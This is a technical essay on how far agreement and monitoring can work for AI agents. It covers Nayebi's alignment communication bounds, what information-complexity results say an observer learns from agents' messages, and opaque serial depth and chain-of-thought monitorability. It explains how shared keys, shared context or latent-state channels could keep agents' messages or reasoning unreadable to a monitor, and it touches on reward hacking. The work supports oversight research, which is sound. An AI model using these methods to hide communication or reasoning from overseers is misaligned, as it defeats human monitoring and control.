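In Nayebi's model, each objective gives each of the D possible states of the world a score between 0 and 1. Two agents agree on an objective if their expected scores differ by at most ε with probability above 1 − δ. Every pair of agents must agree on every objective, and the agents may have different priors.

The general lower bound is an existence result. There are objectives, states and priors for which every protocol, deterministic or randomised, must exchange

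Ω(M N² log(1/ε)) bits,

where Ω means "at least some constant times". The bound allows the agents unlimited computing power.

The proof is in the extended version, *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025). Each agent holds a private number, which we can take to lie between 0 and 1, and the objective is the sum of these numbers. The agents share a uniform prior. Two agents estimate the sum differently because each knows its own number and has to guess the other's. To bring their estimates within ε of each other, a pair must exchange at least log2((1 − δ)/2ε) bits. Nayebi adds this bound over all N(N − 1)/2 pairs, which gives the N² factor, and then over all M objectives.

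With ten agents, five objectives, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, each of the 45 pairs of agents needs 5.57 bits per objective, for a total of 1,253 bits. Doubling the number of objectives doubles the total, and doubling the number of agents more than quadruples it.

However, adding up the pairs is not valid for this example, because one message can help many pairs. Suppose one agent acts as coordinator. Every other agent rounds its number to one of 100 values and sends the result to the coordinator in seven bits. The coordinator adds up the rounded numbers, including its own, and sends everyone the total. Each agent then corrects the total for its own rounding error. No rounding error exceeds 0.005, so no two agents' corrected totals differ by more than 0.01.

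| Agents | Objectives | Nayebi's count over pairs | Protocol with a coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 1,253 bits | 765 bits |
| 10 | 10 | 2,506 bits | 1,530 bits |
| 20 | 5 | 5,291 bits | 1,710 bits |

With a coordinator, communication grows only slightly faster than N. The example also breaks the model's rule that scores lie between 0 and 1. To satisfy it, we would have to divide the sum by N. Any two agents' estimates would then differ by at most 1/N, so 100 agents would agree to within 0.01 without communicating.

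Some other objective might require more communication, but Aaronson's theorem for larger groups limits how much more. If N agents share a prior and send messages through a network of diameter d, every pair can reach agreement after on the order of Nd²/(δε²) messages. With a coordinator, d is 2. Nayebi shows that two-bit messages are enough for groups as well. So for agents with a common prior and for fixed ε and δ, communication need not grow faster than N.

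The growth with M is better supported. If each objective depends on separate, independent numbers, the agents have to communicate about each one. Overlapping objectives may need less communication.

Computers can handle linear growth in M. Even by Nayebi's count, ten agents could agree on a million objectives by exchanging about 31 megabytes. But a person who spent ten seconds on each objective would need nearly 2,800 hours. Nayebi's conclusion that aligning AI with "all human values" is intractable depends on there being exponentially many objectives, such as one for every state of the world.

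### When the priors differ

Nayebi measures the distance ν between two priors by adding up how much they differ on each state. If one agent gives rain a probability of 0.6 and another gives it 0.5, ν is 0.2, because they differ by 0.1 on rain and 0.1 on dry weather.

For "smooth" protocols, which must leave the agents' beliefs closer together than they started, the lower bound becomes Ω(MN²(ν + log(1/ε))). The ν term makes little difference because ν is at most 1 here.

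A third bound depends on the number of states:

Ω(M N² (Dν + log(1/ε))) bits.

It covers protocols in which the agents first establish a common prior by a particular method and each bit then changes the relative likelihood of any two states by at most a fixed factor. Nayebi considers this limit realistic because people and machines usually update their beliefs gradually. But the limit rules out plain statements of fact, which can eliminate a state completely. For example, an honest agent never says "the server is down" when the server is up, so hearing that message rules out every state in which the server is up.

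This restriction makes a large difference. With 20 yes-or-no facts, there are about a million states. For ten agents, five objectives and ν = 0.1, the bound is about 52 million bits, ignoring constants. If the agents could state facts, one could act as coordinator. Each of the other nine could send it everything they know about the state in 20 bits, and the coordinator could send back the combined knowledge in another 20. For five objectives, this would take 1,800 bits in total.

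### The algorithms

Nayebi also gives an algorithm that handles one objective at a time. The agents exchange estimates until their beliefs are compatible with some common prior. According to the analysis, at least one agent learns something new within every N or so messages. Each of the N agents can learn something new at most D times, so this stage takes on the order of N²D messages. The agents then adopt the common prior and follow Aaronson's protocol. For all M objectives, the total is

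O(MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²)) messages.

The large exponents come from guarding against the worst case. On a ring, Aaronson's bound is on the order of N³/(δε²) messages, but Nayebi uses a looser version, N³/(δ²ε²). To ensure that all pairs agree on all objectives at once, Nayebi divides the permitted failure probability δ by MN². Because δ is squared, this multiplies the bound by M²N⁴, and repeating the procedure for every objective multiplies it by another M, giving M³N⁷/(δ²ε²). With a coordinator instead of a ring, N⁷ would fall to N⁵.

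Nayebi describes the upper and lower bounds as matching closely, up to polynomial terms, but those terms can be very large. In the example with ten agents and five objectives, the second term alone is five quadrillion messages, ignoring constants.

The first stage also cannot resolve every difference between priors. Suppose two forecasters have no evidence about tomorrow's weather, and one starts at 60% for rain and the other at 50%. Each will say the same thing whether or not it is going to rain, so neither gives the other a reason to update, however long they talk. A common prior rules this out, because disagreement then always leads to a message that surprises someone. The algorithm therefore works only if the agents have private evidence that can bring their beliefs together or are willing to change their priors for some other reason.

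### Limited computing power and noisy messages

Real agents cannot calculate their expectations exactly, so Nayebi also considers agents that can only evaluate an objective in a given state and draw random samples from one another's priors. To interpret a message, such an agent must simulate what the others might have known and said at each earlier step. If it tries B possibilities per step, a conversation of T messages requires on the order of B^T samples. The time can then grow exponentially with N²D.

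The agents also add random noise to their messages. Aaronson introduced the noise to hide small sampling errors, which can push an estimate across the boundary between two messages, say from "medium" to "high". Nayebi also uses it to represent unclear communication, but the result needs noise of a suitable shape, and even uniform noise does not work. The result also does not cover agents that mislead on purpose.

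A common prior removes the bound's dependence on D, but the bound can still be enormous. For two agents, one objective and ε = δ = 1/2, Nayebi calculates an upper bound on the number of steps that has about 19 trillion digits. This bound applies to one method, which also requires the agents' conversation to be hard to distinguish from one between perfect Bayesians. Without that requirement, the agents could agree by both saying 50%.

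A lower bound also applies to protocols that use this kind of sampling. If two priors differ only by a small ν, the agents may need on the order of 1/ν samples to find the difference. When the difference concerns a state with probability about e^(−D), the number of samples grows like e^D.

Nayebi concludes from this that reward hacking, where an agent earns a high score without doing what people wanted, is inevitable in large state spaces. The proof supports the narrower claim that random sampling misses rare states. It does not show that an agent will find and exploit those states, or apply to checks that look for them directly. If one command in a million deletes a customer database, a random sample of 10,000 commands has a 99% chance of missing it. A filter that blocks every deletion command would catch it without sampling.

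### How much agreement oversight needs

Nayebi recommends that developers focus on a small set of objectives and test the situations where mistakes would be most dangerous, instead of covering all states evenly. This advice is sensible even if the N² bound is wrong, because people's time is limited and random tests rarely find rare dangers. The definition of agreement also supports it. With δ = 0.05, agents can disagree completely in 5% of cases and still count as agreeing, and those cases could include every disaster. Nayebi therefore suggests setting separate values of ε and δ for safety-critical situations.

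Oversight can also require much less than agreement between all pairs, since it may be enough for each AI agent to agree with the person in charge. If one person has to agree with nine agents on one safety objective, Nayebi's count per pair gives about 50 bits instead of 1,253.

A person with a veto needs even less, because they can block an action once they know it violates a limit, even if they don't share the agents' estimate of its value. The veto is one bit, but the evidence for it may take many more, as with the privacy rule, where no single log could show whether it was broken. A veto also works only if there is a safe alternative, such as waiting. If an agent controls a hospital's power supply, both acting and waiting can do harm, so the person needs reliable estimates of the harm from each.

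In a June 2026 talk, Nayebi presented the same bounds and proposed human control as one of the few objectives that most people could accept. An agent that meets this objective lets humans intervene and does not resist or manipulate attempts to correct it. Nayebi would rank such safety objectives above the agent's ordinary task, so that doing the task better could never compensate for a loss of control.

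A common prior is a more reasonable assumption for copies of one model, which have the same training and may start with nearly the same beliefs, than for a person and a model. Aaronson points out that differences between people's priors may come from earlier experiences, such as the influence of friends or teachers. Even if that is true, a person and a model cannot exchange everything that shaped them.

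*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) gives protocols that run in polynomial time and need no common prior. They replace perfect Bayesian reasoning with forms of calibration. In the simplest form, events to which an agent gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. The paper also shows that Bayesian agents with a common prior can reach agreement by exchanging only their preferred actions, and that this takes on the order of 1/(εδ) rounds.

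These results make agreement look far more practical than Nayebi's bounds for agents that sample do. But people can check calibration only on questions that come up often and have known outcomes. They can check an agent's forecasts of routine software failures this way, but not its estimate of the risk of an unprecedented disaster.

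## What an observer learns when two agents compute AND

Agents that only need to agree can sometimes do so without revealing anything they know. If they have to get an answer right, their messages usually have to depend on their data, so anyone reading the messages may learn some of it. Researchers know exactly how much a reader learns in one very small task, the AND function, where two agents each hold one bit and want to know whether both bits are 1.

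Suppose a company pays an invoice only if two agents approve it. One agent checks the price and the other checks the delivery. Each holds a 1 if it approves and a 0 if it doesn't. In the simplest protocol, the first agent sends its bit. If the bit is 0, both agents know the company won't pay, and they stop. If it is 1, the second agent sends its bit, which determines whether the company pays.

If all four pairs of input bits are equally likely, the inputs have 2 bits of entropy. Half of the time, the first agent rejects the invoice, and an observer who reads the messages learns that agent's input but nothing about the second agent's. The other half of the time, the observer learns both inputs. On average, the observer learns 1.5 of the 2 bits, whereas the answer alone would reveal only 0.81 bits.

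### External and internal information cost

Let X and Y be the two agents' private data and Π the transcript. The external information cost of a protocol is I(XY; Π), the amount an observer of the transcript learns about both agents' data. The internal information cost is I(X; Π | Y) + I(Y; Π | X), the amount the agents learn about each other's data beyond what they could infer from their own.

In the invoice protocol with uniform bits, the second agent always learns the first agent's bit, and the first learns the second's half of the time. The internal cost is therefore 1.5 bits as well. Weinstein (2015) notes in *Information Complexity and the Quest for Interactive Compression (Survey)* that the two costs are always equal when the agents' data are independent. They can differ when the data are correlated. For example, if the two agents always reach the same verdict, neither learns anything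 new from the protocol, so its internal cost is zero, but an observer who doesn't know the verdict still learns one bit.

The external cost is never lower than the internal cost, because the observer starts out knowing less than either agent. Neither cost can exceed the average number of bits the agents send. Braverman and Minzer (2021), in *New Separations Results for External Information*, describe tasks that two agents can solve at an internal cost of about k bits, but for which every protocol has an external cost that grows exponentially with k.

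### The exact values for AND

The information cost of a function is the least information that a protocol computing it can reveal, for the distribution of inputs that makes this amount largest. In *From Information to Exact Communication*, Braverman, Garg and colleagues (2012) calculated that AND has an internal cost of about 1.4923 bits and an external cost of log2 3, or about 1.585 bits.

*A note on exact external information complexity* (Wunderlich, 2026) gives a short proof of the external value. Suppose the two agents never both reject an invoice, and the other three pairs of bits, (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1), are equally likely. The pair (1,1) can't have the same transcript as either of the others, because its answer is different. The pairs (0,1) and (1,0) can't share a transcript either, because then, as in the proof for equality, two agents that both hold a 1 could also produce it, and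 they would wrongly conclude that one of them had rejected the invoice. The transcript therefore identifies the pair, and the observer learns all log2 3 bits. No distribution can force the agents to reveal more, because the simple protocol has only three possible transcripts, whose entropy is at most log2 3 bits.

The same argument works for k agents that must all approve. The hardest case is when either all of them approve or exactly one rejects, and these k + 1 possibilities are equally likely. The transcript must identify which one occurred, so the observer learns log2(k + 1) bits. For 100 agents this is 6.7 bits, so the disclosure the task can force grows much more slowly than the number of agents. The observer learns even less, about two of the 100 agents' 100 bits on average, if each agent approves with probability one half and they speak in turn until one rejects.

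These values hold only if the agents must give the right answer on every pair of bits, including pairs that never occur. If they never both approve and only have to be right on pairs that do occur, they can always answer "no" without sending anything, as Filmus, Hatami and colleagues (2017) show in *Information complexity of the AND function in the two-party, and multiparty settings*. Allowing a small error matters less, because Braverman and colleagues prove that the information revealed approaches the zero-error value as the error shrinks.

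The agents may flip private coins, but any random bits they share count as part of the transcript, so the observer sees them. Wunderlich's model also excludes information sent through silence or timing.

For uniform bits, agents can reveal less than they do in the simple protocol. In a protocol by Braverman and colleagues, a clock runs from 0 to 1. An agent that holds a 0 picks a random moment and announces then that the answer is "no", unless the other agent has already done so. An agent that holds a 1 waits. If the clock runs out with no announcement, both agents hold 1s. Whenever the answer is "no", which is three quarters of the time, the observer remains unsure about the bit of the agent that did not speak, compared with half of the time in the simple protocol. The observer learns 1.36 bits on average from the clock protocol, and no protocol can reveal less.

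Agents that send ordinary messages can only approximate the clock, by dividing it into steps and saying "not yet" at each one. With r rounds, the best protocol reveals more than the minimum by an amount proportional to 1/r². Filmus and colleagues repaired a gap in the proof that the clock protocol is optimal. For some distributions, they also extended the result to larger teams that communicate on a shared board.

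Researchers know the exact external information cost of few functions. Suppose two agents are each editing file A, file B or neither, and want to know whether they are editing the same file. Wunderlich shows that the cost of this function is between 2.121 and 2.131 bits. Apart from relabelled versions, it is the only yes-or-no function with three possible inputs per agent whose exact cost is still unknown.

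### Many decisions at once

If the verdicts on the company's invoices are independent, the internal information cost of deciding n invoices is exactly n times that of deciding one.

The minimum internal cost for a million invoices is a million times the minimum for one. It can't be higher, since the agents can run the best protocol for each invoice separately. To show that it can't be lower, suppose a protocol for a million invoices had a lower internal cost. Two agents with a single real invoice could put it at a random position among 999,999 invented ones and run that protocol. On average, they would reveal less about the real invoice than the minimum, which is impossible.

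Inventing verdicts for the other invoices is the difficult part. If the agents' verdicts on an invoice are correlated, the agents can't invent them separately, but if they drew all the verdicts in public, the protocol could reveal too much about the real invoice. In the proof Weinstein presents, the agents publicly draw the first agent's verdicts for all invoices before the real one and the second agent's verdicts for all invoices after it. Each agent then fills in its own missing verdicts in private.

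Since agents must send at least as many bits as they reveal, this gives a lower bound on communication for the whole batch. Braverman and Rao (2011), in *Information Equals Amortized Communication*, proved that the communication needed per copy approaches the internal cost as the number of copies grows, provided that the agents may make occasional errors. For a million invoices, the two agents need about 1.49 million bits in the worst case, compared with 2 million if they send each other all their verdicts. The worst case occurs when both approve 39% of the invoices, both reject 8%, and they disagree on the rest. A similar analysis gives the exact constant for set disjointness with two logs, about 0.48 bits per item when the permitted error is close to zero.

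For AND, what the observer learns also adds up across invoices. If the agents never make an error, the argument about three pairs applies to each invoice separately, so in the worst case the observer learns 1.585 million bits about a million invoices. For other functions, a batch can reveal much less to an observer than the sum of what its jobs would reveal separately. Braverman and Minzer construct a function for which solving one copy reveals on the order of k bits to an observer, but agents can solve many copies together without errors by exchanging only about √k bits per copy, up to logarithmic factors, and so reveal no more than that. A monitor therefore can't assume that a team reveals as much on a large batch as the sum of what it would have to reveal on each job alone.

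### A shared key

So far, the observer could interpret any message the agents could. Now suppose the two agents share a key, a random bit R that the observer does not know. If R is 0, the first agent sends its bit X unchanged, and if R is 1, it sends the opposite. The second agent knows R, so it can recover X. The observer sees a 0 or a 1 with equal probability whatever X is, so the message has no mutual information with X. With a fresh key bit for every bit they send, agents can encrypt any protocol without making it longer.

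This does not contradict the value of log2 3, because the definition of external cost gives the observer all the random bits that the agents share. An observer who has R can again determine X from the message.

Encryption does not hide the pattern of messages. In the invoice protocol, the second agent replies only if the first approves. An observer who can't read either message can still count them, and so learns the first agent's bit. If the agents' bits are uniform, the observer learns 1 of the 1.5 bits of information that the unencrypted protocol reveals. The transcript reveals nothing only if the pattern is the same for all inputs.

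A key also doesn't reduce the communication that a task requires. Once the key is fixed, an encrypted protocol that is always right is an ordinary deterministic protocol, so the usual lower bounds apply. With or without a key, AND takes at least two bits on its worst input, and the minimum traffic for k-hop questions is the same. The figure of 1.49 million bits for a million invoices still holds too, because Braverman and colleagues proved it for agents that may share random bits. The agents still have to tell each other as much about their data, but the observer no longer learns it.

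Hiding a message from an observer with unlimited computing power requires a key with at least as much entropy as the message. In practice, software encrypts very long messages with a key of a few hundred bits, so secrecy depends on the assumption that the observer can't break the encryption in a reasonable time.

Two parties with correlated data may not need to agree on a key beforehand. Tyagi, Narayan and Gupta (2010), in *When is a Function Securely Computable?*, studied parties that talk in public and all want to learn the value of a function without revealing it to an eavesdropper. Over a long series of observations, they can do this if the function's entropy is below the secret key capacity, the rate at which the parties can turn their data into shared secret bits. They cannot do it if the entropy is above that capacity.

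In one example from the 2010 paper, two parties each record a long series of bits and want to know where the two series differ. If 0s and 1s are equally common, the parties can find out without revealing the answer to an eavesdropper, as long as the series differ in less than about 11% of places. *Converses for Secret Key Agreement and Secure Computing* (2014) adds a condition that any secure computation must meet, even a single one without a long series. In the 2010 model, the eavesdropper sees only the messages, so the result does not apply to a monitor that also has the parties' data.

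### Secure multi-party computation

Encryption hides the agents' data from outsiders, but the agents still see each other's. Secure multi-party computation, which Andrew Yao and others developed in the 1980s, also hides each agent's data from the other agents. Each agent learns only the answer and whatever it can work out from the answer and its own input.

Addition is the easiest case. Suppose three agents want to know the total of their private budgets, which is less than 100. The first agent has a budget of 20. It picks two random numbers from 0 to 99, say 93 and 56, and then chooses a third, 71, so that the three add up to a number ending in 20. It keeps 71, sends 93 to the second agent and sends 56 to the third. The other two agents split and share their budgets in the same way. Each agent then adds up the three numbers it holds and announces the last two digits of the result. The three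 announcements add up to a number whose last two digits are the total budget. No agent can tell how the rest of the total is divided between the other two.

In 1988, two groups of researchers (Ben-Or, Goldwasser and Wigderson; Chaum, Crépeau and Damgård) proved that parties can compute any function with this kind of protection, however much computing power the parties have. Their protocols need a private link between every two parties and a limit on how many parties pool what they have seen. Those who pool must be fewer than half of the total if they otherwise follow the protocol, and fewer than a third if they may also cheat.

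With two agents, each is half of the team, and Braverman and Minzer note that such protection is impossible for most functions unless the agents' computing power is limited. The internal cost of AND measures how far two agents fall short of this protection. If the bits are uniform, an agent that holds a 1 learns the other's bit from the answer alone, while an agent that holds a 0 learns nothing from it. The answer therefore reveals an average of half a bit to each agent, or one bit in total. But every protocol has an internal cost of at least 1.36 bits, so its messages reveal at least 0.36 bits more than the answer does.

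Two agents can keep this additional information hidden in practice if certain problems in cryptography are as hard as researchers believe. Their messages still contain the information, but extracting it would take far too long. This doesn't hide what the answer itself reveals. If the answer to AND is "yes", both agents know each other's bit, however they computed the answer.

A protocol can hide data from the participants without hiding it from a monitor. In the budget example, a monitor that reads every link and the announcements can work out everyone's budget. It sees the two numbers each agent sent, and it can find the number the agent kept by subtracting the two the agent received from the one it announced. The 1988 proofs assume that nobody can read the links this way. If the agents encrypt the links and the monitor does not have the keys, it learns only what they announce.

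### Required traffic and readable content

None of these works is about language models, so applying them to AI teams is an inference. Their results about traffic carry over most easily. If a task needs information from both sides of a split, some of it must cross, whatever code the agents use. As with parity, a monitor that can't read the messages can still check whether there are enough of them for the task.

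The task guarantees that a monitor can read something in the agents' messages only if the monitor has everything the agents use to interpret them, including the protocol and any keys. In the theorems, the observer has all of this by definition. Anything that AI agents know and the monitor doesn't could in principle work as a key.

This can happen without any intent to hide anything. If one agent writes "same problem as the last invoice", an agent that saw the last invoice understands the message, but a monitor that sees only this conversation does not. A monitor that also has the agents' instructions and earlier messages is closer to the observer in the theorems. Copies of one model also share their training, but if that is all they share, it gives them no secret from a monitor that runs the same model.

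Language models also break some of the other conditions. They make mistakes, they don't follow a fixed protocol, and nobody knows the exact distribution of their inputs. A real pair of agents could therefore reveal less than the 1.36 bits per invoice by answering wrongly, and will often reveal much more, because models tend to explain their verdicts.

Even a monitor that can interpret everything is guaranteed to learn only what the task requires. In the invoice example, that is at most the two agents' verdicts. If the agent responsible for the price sends a 1, the monitor learns that the agent approved the invoice, but not whether it looked at the price.

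## Long reasoning that has to pass through text

An agent's chain of thought may show whether it looked at the price on an invoice, because models often write down steps there that they would leave out of a message. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (*Chain of Thought Monitorability*, 2025) recommend that developers monitor this text, but warn that changes in model development could make it less informative. How much a monitor can rely on this text depends partly on how much a model can work out without writing anything.

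A transformer is a stack of layers. To choose the next token, it passes the text so far through the layers in order, and each layer can use only what the layers below it have computed for the current token and earlier ones. Within a layer, the model does many calculations in parallel. But an upper layer's results can't reach a lower layer until the model writes a token, which enters at the bottom of the stack in the next pass.

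Suppose a model with 26 layers could follow one link in a chain of facts per layer. It could follow 26 links before writing a token. To follow 100 links, it would need four passes and would have to write down at least three intermediate results to carry the work from one pass to the next.

### Opaque serial depth

Counting layers gives only a rough limit, since some layers do many more operations in a row than others. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, count elementary steps instead. They describe a neural network as a circuit of gates. Each gate does one simple operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers or applying a fixed function to one number. The length of a path is the number of gates on it, and the depth of a network f is the length of the longest path in the shallowest circuit that computes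 the same function:

Depth(f) = min over circuits C of (max over paths P in C of length(P)).

The number of gates in C may grow no faster than a fixed power of the number of parameters in the network. Without this limit, a circuit could store the answer to every possible input in an enormous table, and we could learn little about the network from the circuit's depth.

Some points in the computation are readable, such as the prompt and each token the model writes. The opaque serial depth is the largest depth of any stretch of computation between these points. For an ordinary language model, the deepest stretch is a single pass through the layers.

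Brown-Cohen and colleagues count the steps in a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each unit in the first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies a fixed function, which takes two steps. Each unit in the second layer multiplies four numbers by their weights (one step), adds the results (two steps) and applies the function (one step), which takes four steps in total. The addition takes two steps because the circuit can add two pairs at once and then add the two sums. The output multiplies and adds in the same way but applies no function, so it takes three steps. The whole network therefore takes 2 + 4 + 3 = 9 steps.

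They also applied the method to Google's Gemma 3 family of language models. T is the length of the text in tokens, and the last column gives the bound for the longest text each model can handle.

| Model | Upper bound | At maximum length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 log2 T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 log2 T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 log2 T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 log2 T | 11,662 |

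The smallest model has 26 layers. In 22 of them, each token can attend to only the last 512 tokens, and each of these layers takes 169 steps. In the other four, tokens can attend to the whole text, and each layer takes 181 steps. Reading in the token and choosing the next one add 48 steps, for a total of 4,490. Doubling the length of the text adds only eight steps.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues released a program that does such calculations in seconds, though its bounds for Gemma 3 are about 28% higher than those they worked out by hand. It gave a depth bound of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. They infer that mixture-of-experts models probably have a lower depth. However, the one they tested had 28 layers, compared with 48 in Gemma 3 12B, and handled much shorter texts, so the comparison does not isolate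 the effect of the experts.

### Designs that need less text

The depth can be far greater in models that carry internal states forward without turning them into text. In the formulas below, L is the number of layers and D is the number of values in each internal state. The examples use the dimensions of Gemma 3 1B and ignore constants, so their values can be compared only with one another.

| Design | Opaque serial depth, up to a constant | Example |
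|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | L (log T + log D) | 676 |
| Recurrent network | (L + T) log D | 361,000 |
| Latent reasoning for K steps | L K (log T + log D) | 676,000 for K = 1,000 |
| Persistent unreadable memory | no limit in terms of L, T and D | – |

A recurrent network carries an internal state from each token to the next, so an opaque path can run through the entire text. In latent reasoning, the model feeds its final internal state back into the first layer instead of writing a token. A thousand such steps form one opaque path through a thousand forward passes.

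A persistent memory that stores internal states can also connect separate jobs. Each time the model retrieves a state, works on it and stores the result, the depth increases. If the memory holds only ordinary text notes, the depth stays the same.

Text can be readable without explaining how a model reached its answer. Text diffusion models, for example, revise a whole passage over several drafts. Each draft counts as readable, so the depth is that of a single revision. But if one draft gives the answer as 8 and the next gives it as 7, a monitor can see that the answer changed without seeing why.

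### What counts as readable

Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave it to the user to decide which points are readable. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a fixed rule. A model's output counts as readable text if it meets three conditions:

- The model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people can understand, such as prose, code or images.
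- Developers have not added other kinds of output, such as internal states or new tokens without a human meaning.
- Developers have not modified the model to treat the output as a different kind of data, for example as a code for internal states.

Anyone who knows the design and the training plan can apply this rule before training starts. To make that possible, the measure excludes the effects of ordinary training and prompting on the text, so a model's measured depth stays the same even if its chain of thought gradually turns into gibberish during training.

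Sheffield and colleagues also allow more powerful gates, which can compute any function of two 32-bit values. With these, they calculate a depth of 1,954 for Gemma 3 1B instead of 4,490, so depths are comparable only under the same counting rules. For a standard transformer that reads S tokens and has internal states of d values, the depth is roughly

L (4 log2 d + log2 S + 17),

with each logarithm rounded up. A model with 100 layers, states of 16,384 values and a text of about a million tokens has a depth of 9,300. Doubling the size of its states raises this to 9,700, while doubling the number of layers raises it to 18,600.

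Across models with public weights, depth has grown roughly as the fourth root of the number of parameters used per token, so a model that uses sixteen times as many parameters is about twice as deep. If training computation keeps growing fivefold a year, Sheffield and colleagues expect the depth of ordinary transformers to double every three to four years. No public model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000.

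Two recent models have unusually high depths for their number of layers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro repeatedly rescales groups of 16 numbers, which adds 12,200 steps along one path. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their measure, because a calculation this small could not contain dangerous reasoning. They are more concerned about Kimi-K3, whose depth comes from a form of recurrence, but they still expect it to be less worrying than a model that reached the same depth by adding layers.

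In September 2026, the measure came up in a public dispute about GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's frontier model. The Information had reported that Astra runs some of its layers several times before writing a token. Running all of a model's layers k times multiplies its depth by k. Kahn (2026) reported in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model…* that several researchers worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of its frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

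Sheffield and colleagues quote this statement and point out that it is compatible with a substantial increase in depth. OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been no deeper than GPT-4, so Astra could be two or three times as deep as they were. Ryan Greenblatt, a co-author, asked whether OpenAI could easily raise the number of repetitions later. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites some evidence that this would not help much. The largest published model of this type uses only two repetitions, and some smaller ones get worse with more. However, none of these models is close to Astra's size.

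### A team as one computation

A circuit can connect one network's outputs to another's inputs, so a whole team's computations can form a single graph. If the agents communicate in text, each message is readable and ends the opaque paths leading to it. Sheffield and colleagues conclude that communicating in text adds no opaque serial depth beyond that of a single pass. A thousand agents that write to each other for a month therefore have the same opaque serial depth as the deepest model among them.

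Suppose instead that 20 copies of Gemma 3 1B work in a line, and each feeds its final internal state into the first layer of the next. The longest opaque path runs through 20 passes, which raises the bound from 4,490 to about 90,000 steps. If 19 copies send their states to the twentieth at the same time, the longest path covers only two passes, or about 9,000 steps. The depth depends on the longest chain of handovers, so adding agents that work in parallel does not increase it.

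Researchers are already building systems that replace text in this way. Rossi, Raghunath and Wu (2026) want to avoid text because the sender has to write out its state one token at a time, which is slow and loses information. Their system, described in *Latent Cache Flow*, instead transfers parts of a model's cache, the numerical record that each layer keeps of the text so far. A small adapter translates the sender's cache for the receiving model and passes on a summary of what the receiver does not yet know. In early experiments, this was 8.5 times as fast as communicating in text. In *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026), a similar system gave better results than text in 33 of 36 combinations of tasks and Qwen3 models when the agents did not share context.

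Sheffield and colleagues urge developers not to build large groups of agents that communicate through their internal states, even if models that reason at length without text become unavoidable. They expect that once such models exist, connecting them this way may be very easy. *KVMARK* (2026) deals with the separate risk that someone might tamper with a cache on its way between agents. According to *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* (2026), agents in deployed systems still communicate in text.

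Agents can exchange internal states without lengthening the opaque path. *Agent Primitives* (2026) joins the sender's cache to the receiver's layer by layer, so each of the receiver's layers reads what the same layer of the sender produced. If the sender's cache comes only from ordinary text, no information passes from an upper layer back to a lower one. It then follows from the definition that the longest opaque path is no longer than if one model had read everything itself. But a monitor that reads messages would have nothing to read.

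Sheffield and colleagues also suggest measuring the total computation done by any group of models that communicate without readable text, which would reflect this change. If 100 agents that each do the same amount of computation exchange internal states, the total is 100 times that of a single agent, regardless of depth.

### Does hard work have to be written down?

An upper bound on depth helps oversight because it limits how many steps in a row a model can take without writing anything down. We can conclude that a model must write something during a task only if we also know that the task needs more steps than the bound allows. Checking an invoice against a price list takes very few steps, so an agent does not have to write any of them down.

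For harder tasks, the argument depends on unproved conjectures that some problems a computer can solve in a reasonable time still need many steps in a row, however many processors share the work. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of planning when actions have uncertain results. The conjectures concern how the number of steps grows with problem size, so even if true, they do not show that a particular plan needs more than 11,662 steps.

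Some tasks also need fewer sequential steps than they seem to. Suppose each entry in a table points to another entry, and a model has to find where 1,024 jumps lead. It could work out where two jumps lead from every entry, then four, then eight, and finish in ten rounds instead of 1,024. This takes much more work in total, but a transformer can do a lot of work in parallel. The bound for k-hop questions still holds because it applies when the facts are split among different agents.

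The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving asked experts on circuits about the argument. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* reports that their shared view so far was that limiting depth helps significantly only if the limit is very low.

Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) support this concern. The institute gave models mathematics problems and did not let them write out any steps. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), reports that Astra solved problems that take strong competition students about 40 minutes, while earlier models had managed only problems that take about six.

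A modest increase in depth could explain such a jump. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites a rough estimate that 1.3 times as many layers double the length of the tasks a model can do without written reasoning. At that rate, going from six minutes to 40 would take about twice as many layers. The estimate comes from experiments with several confounding factors. Repeating layers may also help less than adding new ones, and better training may account for part of the gain. Still, a model whose depth is "within a factor of two" of an older one could do much longer tasks without written reasoning.

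A model that has to reason in text may still write text that people can't follow. Training by trial and error rewards whatever text helps the model solve the task, whether or not it is readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect that current models' chains of thought are still mostly readable, because the models first learned to write from human text, but that much more training of this kind could make them less so. The text may then contain the computation without the monitor being able to learn anything from it, as with two agents that share a key.

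One way to test for this is to reword the chain of thought while keeping its ordinary meaning. If the model then performs worse, it may have been relying on something a human reader would miss. Because rewording can also confuse a model for harmless reasons, researchers first train it briefly on reworded text. Sheffield and colleagues consider it unclear how well current models would do on a strict version of this test.

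### How well monitors read chains of thought

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how much a monitor can learn from a model's reasoning. Astra performed tasks, and a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, answered questions about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint had influenced its answer, which steps it had used to solve a problem, or whether it had cheated on a programming task. The score is the share of true cases that the monitor recognised, multiplied by the share of other cases that it correctly cleared. A monitor that got 90% of the first group and 80% of the second right would score 0.72.

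Monitors that could read the chain of thought did substantially better than monitors that saw only Astra's actions and final answers, and they generally did better when the chain of thought was longer. But for most lengths, Astra's reasoning helped them less than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model. OpenAI attributes the overall decline mainly to Astra writing shorter chains of thought, which were also more often empty or nearly empty. We would expect shorter chains if Astra needs to write less to solve the same tasks.

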